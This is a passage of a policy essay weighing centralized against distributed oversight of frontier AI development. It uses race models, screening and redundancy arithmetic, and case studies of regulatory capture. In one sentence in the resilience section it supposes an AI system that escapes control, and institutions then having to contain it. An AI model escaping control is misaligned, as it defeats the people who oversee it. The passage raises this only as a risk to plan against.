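Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a closer merger in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the government to take a leading role by 2027 or 2028, with a core team of a few hundred researchers at a secure site and the companies joining through contracts or a joint venture. This would be a single project only if nobody else in the country could build frontier models. The United States created such a monopoly for nuclear materials by law in 1946, after the war. President Trump's Genesis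 Mission of November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project without creating a monopoly. It set up a computing platform for science and left the private developers in place.

A true single project would centralize development nationally, and probably oversight too, since the government would own or direct the laboratory it was supposed to inspect. Today a researcher who objects to one company's methods can move to another, and a customer can switch, but a single project would remove both options. Congress could still withhold money, and courts could still hear cases that reached them, but secrecy would limit what either knew. Foreign developers would continue unless a treaty or force stopped them.

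### A single international laboratory

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an extreme form of this idea in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would have been the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, and its member states would have banned all other development. MAGIC would have been a highly secure laboratory that put safety first and shared the benefits among its members. Narrow AI, which does one kind of task, would have stayed open to all. The three described a goal without addressing whether governments would agree to it or which laws would enforce the ban.

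Later versions divided the work. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Miotti also co-wrote, proposed an international laboratory, a separate commission for the rules, and a tribunal for disputes. Other writers have modeled a project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which many countries held shares.

All these designs centralize development, and a full monopoly would do so worldwide. They differ in how much they centralize rule-making and oversight. In the most centralized form, one board would run the laboratory, set its safety standards and decide who had broken the ban. In a less centralized form, a separate commission and tribunal would each have their own powers to check the laboratory's director, although the same few governments might control all three bodies. In either form, the host country could take over the site by force.

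### Who could say no

The table shows who could refuse before and after each measure. Unless otherwise noted in a row, "refuse" means to prevent a frontier developer from training or releasing a model.

| Measure | What it centralizes | Who could say no before | Who could say no after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting above a compute threshold | Little, unless it displaces other governments' rules | The developer, its chip suppliers, and courts once there is a legal claim | The same people, with better information |
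| Broad federal preemption of state AI laws | Rules, and oversight where states enforced their own | Congress and each state legislature, by passing a law | Congress, and states only on matters the federal law leaves open |
| License, or a test that can block release | Oversight, and rules if the agency writes them | The developer, its chip suppliers and courts | The same, and the licensing agency |
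| Export controls and chip tracking | Oversight of the chip trade, and development worldwide | To a chip sale: the seller and its own government | To a chip sale: the same, and the United States government |
| Amodei's November 2026 plan | Some oversight, and rules only as a minimum | The developer, its chip suppliers, states and courts | The same, and a federal agency |
| Restricted release by a company | Access to the model | To a customer: the developer, usually only for misuse | To a customer: the developer, for anyone it has not selected |
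| MIRI's draft treaty | Rules worldwide, and oversight in two governments; frontier development stops | Each government within its own territory | The United States and China; other members could be stricter but not more lenient |
| Single national project | Development in one country, and probably oversight | Each company over its own models, chip suppliers, states and courts | The president, Congress through laws and money, and courts in the cases that reach them |
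| Single international laboratory | Development worldwide, and rules and oversight unless separate bodies hold them | Each government over the developers in its territory | The governing member states, any independent tribunal, and the host country by force |

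## The argument that centralization makes oversight easier

People who want fewer frontier developers usually give safety reasons. One builder, or a handful, would be easier to watch and to stop than a crowd of competitors. The strongest form of the argument has four premises:

1. Competing developers cut safety work to stay ahead, and they cut less when there are fewer of them.
2. Fewer sites are easier to protect against theft and easier to inspect.
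3. A single developer could pause at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it.
4. No less centralizing measure would reduce the danger enough.

If all four premises are true, a government has a reason to accept weaker outside checks to avoid a catastrophe. Without the last premise, the argument shows only that centralization has benefits, and a government could seek the same benefits by other means.

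### Competition and safety work

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the claim about competition mathematically. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0, and no more than a disaster when *e* is 1.

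Each team cuts safety until the better chance of winning is no longer worth the added risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds a risk of ε, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, so it lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. When μ and *e* are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

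Teams may instead know only their own capability, or every team's. The table gives the probability of disaster in each case when *e* is 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
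| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. Frontier developers keep some models to themselves but publish many of their test results, so the bottom row is probably closest to their situation.

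A lone team is perfectly safe in this model because a race is the only reason the model includes for skimping on safety. Real developers may also skimp because they are overconfident, short of money or facing a deadline. A working AI also counts as a success in the model whatever the winner does with it, so the model leaves out any harm the winner might do with its power.

The same equations imply that the risk can fall without a change in the number of teams. Halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk in the five-team example from 80 to 60 percent. A regulator who made every team keep *s* at 0.9 or higher would keep the risk at or below 10 percent, however many teams raced. But the regulator would have to measure *s*, and nobody can yet do that reliably for a frontier model.

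Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging all Western AGI development, also countered that regulation could temper a race between companies, and that rivals sometimes compete on safety. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products when customers want them and can tell the difference. That last condition is hard to meet, since customers notice when a chatbot gives wrong answers but not when a model would help a stranger design a pathogen. Forethought conceded that it is hard to regulate such a young field well, and it had no data on which kind of competition has been stronger. Merging the companies might not end the racing, because teams inside one project can also compete.

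Merging one country's developers also leaves their foreign rivals in place. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together used about three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. A merged project could use that compute to build a longer lead over China, which would reduce the pressure to hurry. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps faster. Bureaucracy and a shortage of competing ideas might also slow the American project, and the Chinese government might try to slow it, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought guessed that the race between the two countries would probably intensify. If so, a national merger would end a domestic race that the US government can regulate and intensify an international one outside its control.

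### Security and inspection

A thief who wants a frontier model's weights needs to find only one developer with poor security. If three equally advanced projects each had a 10 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A single project would be safer if its own risk were below that. It could also spend more on security than any one company, and would probably have help from the government's best specialists.

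Forethought argued that a merged project's risk of theft might not stay low, because one large target would attract more serious attacks, and these might come before its defenses were ready. Merging also reduces the number of security systems but not the number of people and buildings. If three companies with 2,000 employees each merge, there are still 6,000 people whom a spy could bribe, and 9,000 if the project grows to that size. A government could also provide strong security to several separate companies, or require it of them. Forethought concluded that merging would protect model weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them.

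The secret Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that Soviet spies worked inside it, but that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb within another year or two without them. Stolen model weights would save a thief much more effort than a stolen bomb design, because a country with the design still has to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, while a copied model can run on a few dozen chips.

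A single site would help inspectors, because a small team could work there permanently and get to know the staff. But if the developer said that a safety test was impossible, inspectors could no longer ask whether a competitor already ran it. Strict security also hinders inspection, since a site that admits only people with clearances shuts out independent experts.

### The power to pause

According to Forethought, a pause would be most useful between AI that matches people and AI that far surpasses them, because systems would then first threaten human survival and researchers could learn the most by studying them. If five developers are a few months apart, any one that stops for a year drops out of the race, so a real pause needs all five. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one misjudges the danger and goes ahead, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A single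 national project could stop for as long as its lead over foreign rivals lasted, so a two-month lead would allow only a short pause. An international project with a true monopoly would not have this limit.

The leaders of a centralized project would still have to want to stop. Forethought argued that a project founded to beat China would find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a comfortable lead. The congressional commission that called for an American program in 2024 gave beating China as its reason. Talk of a winner-take-all contest may also make cooperation between rivals harder, according to *AI race*, an online encyclopedia entry. Bostrom noted that many Manhattan Project scientists had justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but carried on after Germany's defeat.

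The Manhattan Project gives the best example of a single developer stopping to check whether its work was safe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might conceivably set the atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations, which took little time and indicated that this would not happen. Bostrom imagined a case in which the calculations instead left a 1 percent chance of ending all life, and ruling it out would have taken ten more years. He thought the leaders might have gone ahead anyway because they feared Hitler.

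A pause also depends on someone recognizing the danger. Before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. The government's monopoly on nuclear materials did not prevent this mistake. These are only a few episodes from one technology, two of them in wartime, and an AI project in peacetime might have more cautious leaders. Still, they suggest that the reason for founding a project matters as much as its freedom from competitors.

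### Whether anything less would work

Bostrom's 2019 paper contains the most general argument that gentler measures may fail. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out gray because their materials are hard to make. If anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would probably have been destroyed before governments controlled the danger.

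Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defined devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

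He described four ways in which a technology could do this:

- It could make mass destruction easy for small groups, as in the example of the homemade bomb (type 1).
- It could give powerful actors a strong incentive to cause destruction, for instance if a nuclear first strike left the victim unable to retaliate (type 2a).
- It could tempt millions of people into slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation, like a much worse version of global warming (type 2b).
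- It could carry a hidden risk that even well-coordinated and careful people would overlook (type 0).

A model that helped amateurs design pathogens would create the first kind of danger. A race between developers resembles type 2a, because each developer has a reason to take risks that fall on everyone.

Of the four responses Bostrom considered, he found little promise in halting technology, which would be unrealistic and ruinous, or in changing human motives, which would have to reach almost everyone. The other two were extremely effective preventive policing, based on constant surveillance, and global governance strong enough to bind every state. He calculated that if monitoring cost $140 per person each year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He doubted that governments could wait until a danger appeared, because such systems take years to build and instructions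 for causing destruction can spread in days.

Bostrom's argument depends on the hypothesis being true. He left that question open, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also granted that global governance could create a "single point of failure", because a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit an alternative. Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports a strong power to stop dangerous activity more than it supports a single developer. To reduce the risk from biology, Bostrom suggested that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need DNA synthesis machines. The equivalent for AI would be several licensed developers.

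In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a potentially superintelligent being. They recommended resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm from any source.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out the case against central control more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified exceptional restrictions. They argued that keeping dangerous models out of circulation relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly defeat this approach and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared. The controls would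 also have to keep growing, since freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, perhaps until officials decided which research anyone could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan said that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That understates how few companies can make advanced chips, but it is right about finished models, because chip controls cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

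Critics of centralization draw their best evidence from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. The change was still disruptive, and at one stage 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. In biology, an attacker who gets instructions from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances without controlling AI.

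Resilience works only if many organizations do their part, and they often don't. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that it requires "polycentric governance" and admitted that the American government has been poor at the ordinary lawmaking and coordination involved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called resilience the most neglected defense and accepted that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. A month later, in *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States were adopting AI faster than anyone could guard against the risks. A hospital may take years to replace a vulnerable system that a criminal can exploit in an afternoon, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that attackers don't have to wait while organizations change their habits.

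Whether central control is necessary depends on whether defenders can prepare for a dangerous ability between its first appearance at the frontier and the day anyone can get it. If they can, society can be ready even with several developers operating. If they need more time, governments must either speed up preparation by investing in defense or delay the ability's spread by restricting access. If no defense is possible, permanent control is the only option. Preparation is probably quick for many software flaws, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair them. It probably takes much longer for a new pathogen.

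The size of each attack also matters. If one person in a million would commit mass destruction given the means, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. Defenses that stop 99.9 percent of them let eight through. Civilization could survive if each of the eight ruined a city, but it might not survive if even one released a pathogen that killed billions.

Advocates of central control are right if some attack is cheap to mount, enormously destructive and hard to defend against, and if the controllers can keep the means of attack from leaking for as long as the danger lasts, which gets harder each year as algorithms improve. Resilience is the better approach if attacks require steps that defenders can block, and if defenders get good tools early and use them. Where the danger is an AI system that escapes control, resilience also requires that ordinary institutions remain able to contain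 AI. The record in computer security favors resilience, and engineered pandemics are the strongest case for control. Even for pandemics, closer supervision of DNA synthesis would be a narrower remedy than putting all AI development under one organization.

### One overseer for several developers

Many of the promised benefits come from binding every developer at once, which a single overseer could do without combining all development into a single project. The overseer could set one minimum standard of safety, require the same security everywhere and order all developers to pause on the same day. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of international institutions to ask whether the world should put AI rules and oversight under one body.

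The first advantage they found was greater authority. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. When no body has authority over the whole field, rules can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. A central body is also more efficient. It needs one staff of scarce technical experts instead of several, and poorer countries and campaign groups can afford to attend one set of meetings.

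The main drawbacks of centralization are slowness and brittleness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 percent cut among 125 countries. The larger membership may explain much of that delay, so the comparison is weaker evidence about centralization than it seems. But Cihon and colleagues also expected AI talks to be slow because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. Strict rules may also keep powerful countries out. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement dropped most binding obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. An AI body that lacked the United States or China would oversee only part of frontier AI development.

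Cihon and colleagues used "brittleness" to mean that a central institution may fail to adapt, or may come to serve those who lobby it, and that either failure affects everything it handles. A group of separate institutions fails completely only if all of them fail at once. The drawback of having several is that governments can take a dispute to whichever one suits them. Rich countries, led by the United States, moved the rules on intellectual property in trade from one United Nations body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines used the same tactic to leave a stalled forum and win a ban.

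Cihon and colleagues concluded that design matters more than the degree of centralization, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than a fragmented system. They suggested expiry dates and regular renegotiation to keep it adaptable. Their cases are mostly treaties on trade and the environment, which are an imperfect guide to a national licensing agency. One legislature can create such an agency, and courts can enforce its orders, so it would avoid much of the slowness of treaties. It would still be brittle, because if no other body could refuse permission, one mistaken approval would be enough to release a dangerous model.

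## When more decision-makers reduce error and when they add to it

The effect of adding a decision-maker depends on whether it has the right to proceed or the right to stop others. People who want fewer frontier developers are correct that each extra developer could make a disastrous mistake, and people who want overlapping authorities are also correct that each extra overseer could catch one.

### Two ways to combine two judgments

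Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared ways for an organization to combine the judgments of people who sometimes err. If two screeners judge a project independently, each approving it with probability *p*, and both must approve, the project goes ahead with probability *p*². If either can approve it alone, it is blocked only when both reject it, so it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The second probability is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*), for bad projects as well as good ones.

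Suppose, for illustration, that each screener approves 90 percent of safe AI models and 20 percent of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One screener decides | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either may approve | 99% | 36% |

The last two rules differ only on models that one screener approves and the other rejects, which are 18 percent of safe models and 32 percent of dangerous ones. If 99 models in 100 are safe, releasing the models with split reviews is worthwhile unless a dangerous model does more than about 56 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Letting either screener approve a release is therefore sensible for products whose worst failures are annoying, but both should have to approve when a dangerous model could help someone start a pandemic.

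Sah and Stiglitz called the permissive rule a polyarchy and the strict one a hierarchy, because they had markets and bureaucracies in mind. These labels can mislead a reader interested in AI oversight, because independent bodies that each have a veto produce the same decisions as a hierarchy in which every level must approve, as they also showed. Several overseers who can each stop a model therefore make a system stricter, while several developers who can each go ahead make it more permissive.

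Screeners may also change their standards to suit the system they work in. Those in a polyarchy become stricter because they know that others have already rejected some of the projects they see, while those in a hierarchy become more lenient because they know that someone else will check the same project. This can reverse which system does better. In one of the paper's examples, with gains and losses of equal size, the polyarchy did better when most projects were bad. Its screeners set a standard that no bad project could pass, so the second review accepted only good projects that the first had rejected. This result depends on a limit to how badly a screener can misjudge a project, and nobody can promise such a limit for frontier models.

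### The right to proceed

With *n* developers instead of two, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, where *p* is now the chance that a single developer mistakes a dangerous project for a safe one. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) derives this result for people who all want the best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of a project's value, which contain random, unbiased errors. In one example, the project's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. One person acting alone would go ahead 16 percent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, because the most optimistic person decides for all of them.

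In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a dozen or two shipped from Europe in 1859. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Publishing a model's weights is similar, because one developer can do it alone and nobody can recall the copies.

People who know about the curse can correct for it. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, two decision-makers do best if each goes ahead only when a project looks at least 0.54 standard deviations better than neutral. With four decision-makers, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, stressed that the curse is not a flaw in every group of independent agents. But to make the correction, each developer must estimate how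 many others face the same choice, and all of them must hold back, which is difficult when they are racing.

A binding majority vote would work better than letting each developer decide for itself. If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous project, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 23 percent. The chance that three or more misjudge it, and so win a majority vote, is only 0.12 percent. Under these assumptions, the vote is also far safer than leaving the decision to a single developer, which would go ahead 5 percent of the time. American microbiologists made a similar collective decision in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists combine from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar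 conference the following February. They relied on consensus instead of a vote, and consensus would be harder to reach among companies with billions of dollars at stake.

Critics object that lone dissenters have often done good, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admitted this. They discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential, in which case a bias toward acting alone would have done some good. History also contains no example of an error that ended civilization, because nobody would be here to record it. The past success of dissenters is a good reason to protect whistleblowers, but a poor reason to let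 every developer decide whether to take a risk with everyone's lives.

### The right to stop

Adding people who can stop a project reduces the chance that a danger is missed. If each of *k* independent overseers misses a danger with probability *q*, they all miss it with probability *qᵏ*. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted on the blog Farnam Street, used the example of car brakes. If one brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand.

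Martin Landau made this the basis of a theory of government in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Reformers at the time wanted to remove duplication between agencies because it looked wasteful. Landau replied with a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that a machine made of unreliable parts can be reliable if it has enough spares. The method is practical because it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, 2022). Landau and Chisholm later argued in *The arrogance of optimism* (1988) that an organization stripped to the fewest possible parts cannot tolerate errors, because one failure can endanger the whole. They blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on NASA's pursuit of efficiency.

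The formula *qᵏ* applies only if each overseer can stop the project alone. Suppose three overseers each miss a fifth of all dangers. If any one of them can order a halt, a danger gets past them 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of the time. If all three must agree on a halt, a danger gets past them if even one misses it, which happens 1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent of the time. Adding members to a panel that must agree unanimously to order a halt therefore makes it a worse safeguard than a single overseer.

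Extra overseers also stop more projects that should go ahead. If each wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe models, three acting independently will block 27 percent. Bostrom and colleagues described this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Their example was the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Landau's argument counted only one kind of error. Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* extended it to cover both launching too readily, which loses shuttles, and hesitating too often, which loses missions. Where the danger is extreme, delaying a quarter of safe models may be acceptable, but a licensing system that did this to every minor update would be hard to defend.

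### Failures with a shared cause

Overseers who err for the same reason do not protect against each other's mistakes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An airliner with four separate engines should almost never lose them all, but *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses a Boeing 747 that did in 1982, when it flew through volcanic ash and every engine took in the same air.

A standard way to include this in the arithmetic is to split each overseer's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that affects all the overseers at once, and the rest are independent. The chance that all *k* miss a danger is then approximately

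β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)*ᵏ*

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the second is the chance that every overseer fails separately. The formula reduces to *qᵏ* when β is 0 and to *q* when β is 1, so at β = 1 any number of overseers is no better than one.

Adding overseers shrinks only the second term. With *q* = 0.2 and β = 0.1, three overseers all miss a danger 2.6 percent of the time. Ten would still all miss it 2.0 percent of the time, because the shared cause alone accounts for that much. Keeping three overseers and halving β would lower the figure further, to 1.7 percent. Three agencies that run the same test of whether a model can design pathogens share that test's blind spots, so a fourth agency should use a different test.

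### How extra overseers can backfire

Redundancy can also change how people behave. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials and experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article by the political scientist Scott Sagan, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure in three ways:

- Each new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, and one insider may be able to disable the whole force (common-mode error).
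- Guards may be less careful because they expect their colleagues to be watching (social shirking).
- Managers who feel better protected may take more risks (overcompensation).

All three could happen in AI oversight. An inspector with access to a model's weights could steal them. An understaffed agency could approve a model after a quick look because two other agencies will examine it. A developer could test less because it expects the government to find any problem. In the formulas above, shirking raises *q* and overcompensation raises *p*. An insider creates a new danger that the formulas do not include.

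Legislatures may have a similar problem. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes an argument that when several bodies have a say over the same law, each relies on the others to find out what the law would do, so the result can be worse than what a single chamber would have written.

The size of these effects is uncertain. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) shows how much Sagan's result on shirking depends on his assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force as a whole is then most effective with two guards and useless with six. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the force improves until it has five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it quickly becomes almost perfect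 and stays so as many more guards are added. Bunn found no public data that would show which assumption is right, though he thought multiplication more plausible because so many sites employ large guard forces.

He also gave reasons why a larger force might be more effective per guard. It can require two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. Guards who believe they can win are also more likely to fight than to run. A later computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan (2008), *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Insiders made the system backfire and shirking made matters worse, but overcompensation did not make it backfire. Because the simulation assumes how people behave, it cannot show how common these effects are among real guards or regulators.

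Three overseers can still be better than one even if each shirks a good deal. If a lone overseer would miss 20 percent of dangers, three independent ones do better as long as each misses fewer than about 58 percent, since at that rate all three would miss the same danger just under 20 percent of the time. Shirking would have to nearly triple each overseer's failure rate to cancel the benefit. A shared cause that makes all three miss the same dangers can also cancel it, even if each is as diligent as a lone overseer would be.

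### A worked example

The two kinds of right can be combined in one calculation, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured for AI. Suppose each of *n* developers must decide whether to release a dangerous model and wrongly tries to go ahead with probability *p* = 0.05. Each overseer can stop any developer but misses the danger with probability *q* = 0.2. If *m* is the chance that all the overseers miss it, the chance of at least one dangerous release is 1 − (1 − *pm*)*ⁿ*.

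| Overseers | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 23% |
| One | 1% | 4.9% |
| Three, fully independent | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Three, β = 0.1 | 0.13% | 0.64% |
| Three, β = 0.64 | 0.64% | 3.2% |

The risk is 0.2 percent with five developers under three independent overseers, compared with 1 percent with one developer under one overseer, even though adding developers would by itself raise the risk. It is still lower, at 0.64 percent, when a tenth of the overseers' failures have a shared cause.

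With the same overseers, however, one developer is always about five times safer than five. If a merger left three overseers in place, as independent as before, the risk would fall from 0.64 to 0.13 percent. The case for fewer developers is therefore sound if the overseers are unaffected, but it fails if centralization also reduces them to one, because the risk then rises from 0.64 to 1 percent.

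It also fails if three overseers remain but β rises from 0.1 to about 0.64, at which point the single developer is as dangerous as the five were. Nearly two-thirds of each overseer's failures would then have a common source. Such a large rise would be surprising if the overseers merely used similar tests, but less surprising if one official could dismiss all three. Overseers lose their independence partly for political reasons, so the value of a merger depends heavily on whether it gives anyone such power.

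The calculation assumes that the reviews of different developers are independent. If the overseers have a blind spot that lasts from one review to the next, the figure for five developers with β = 0.1 is 0.58 percent instead of 0.64, a negligible difference. Repetition has a larger effect. After 20 such rounds, the chance of at least one dangerous release would be about 12 percent with five developers and 2.6 percent with one.

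A single developer might also have a different *p*, because competition can make developers more or less careful. With the same three overseers and β = 0.1, a single developer would have to go wrong about 25 percent of the time to be as dangerous as five developers who each go wrong 5 percent of the time. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) modeled how managers choose other managers and concluded that managerial quality varies more over time in more centralized systems. The leadership of a single project could therefore be unusually careful in one period and unusually reckless in the next.

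### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example gives the risk of a dangerous release but not how much harm the release would do. If a release by a sole developer did five times as much damage, for instance because no other organization had a comparable model to defend with, the merger that cut the risk from 0.64 to 0.13 percent would leave the expected harm about the same. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, the harm is the same however many developers there are, so only the probability matters.

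Many mistakes are also reversible. A company can withdraw a model that gives bad medical advice, pay compensation and release a better one. In such cases, a society can tolerate many developers and light oversight, and it loses more from blocking good products than from briefly allowing bad ones. But stolen or published weights cannot be recalled, and neither can an engineered virus once it starts to spread. A sensible system would require several approvals for irreversible steps and let developers decide the rest.

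The example keeps *p* and *q* fixed, but developers and overseers also learn from one another's results. According to Acquisition Talk, the United States Defense Department was paying more than $400 million on average for a rocket launch, and learned that it could pay less than $100 million only after SpaceX built its own rocket. An overseer can likewise compare the safety tests of five developers. Such comparisons would have to lower *q* from 0.2 to about 0.05 to offset the greater number of developers in the example with β = 0.1. That is a large improvement to expect from comparison alone, though rivals' discoveries could also lower *p*.

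A central planner can create some of this variety. The Defense Department's planning system under Robert McNamara kept three separate means of delivering nuclear weapons, as a reader of the blog Acquisition Talk pointed out after the blog accused the system of removing duplication. A single AI project could likewise employ rival teams to find technical errors that one team might miss, though all of them would answer to the same leaders.

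The example applies least well to deliberate abuse. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that everyone wants the common good, and the formula for overseers treats their failures as accidents. Bunn noted that security is harder than safety because an intelligent attacker may think of something that the designers did not. A leader who wanted to use a frontier model to take power would look for a weakness that all the overseers shared, such as a common budget or a law that let one person dismiss them. A β estimated from past accidents would then be far too low.

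## How overlapping authorities prevent capture, and when they do not

The formulas for independent overseers treat a missed danger as an accident, but in capture, someone works to make the overseer miss it. This may be the regulated industry or a government faction that wants to turn the regulator against its rivals. Overlapping authorities make both kinds of capture harder if each authority can stop a developer on its own, but they make capture easier if the developer can choose which authority examines it.

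### How an industry wins over its overseer

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If a rule transfers $500 million from 100 million consumers to five companies, each company gains $100 million and will pay lobbyists, lawyers and experts to defend the rule. Each consumer loses $5, too little to justify writing to a legislator, so officials hear mostly from the companies.

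*Regulatory Capture*, a research review by Dal Bó (2006), covers several ways companies influence regulators, including revolving doors (officials who hope for jobs in the industry they regulate), lobbying with selective information, and coercive pressure. Selective information is probably the greatest risk for frontier AI, because developers know far more about their models than any agency does. An honest official who hears only the developers' account of a danger may come to believe it.

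ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepted that regulation does more harm than good in some cases, but did not accept this as a general conclusion from Stigler's theory. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a collection of newer studies, found that capture is a matter of degree. An agency may favor an industry on one rule and enforce another strictly, so designers of oversight should focus on how difficult and expensive capture would be.

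### What overlap adds

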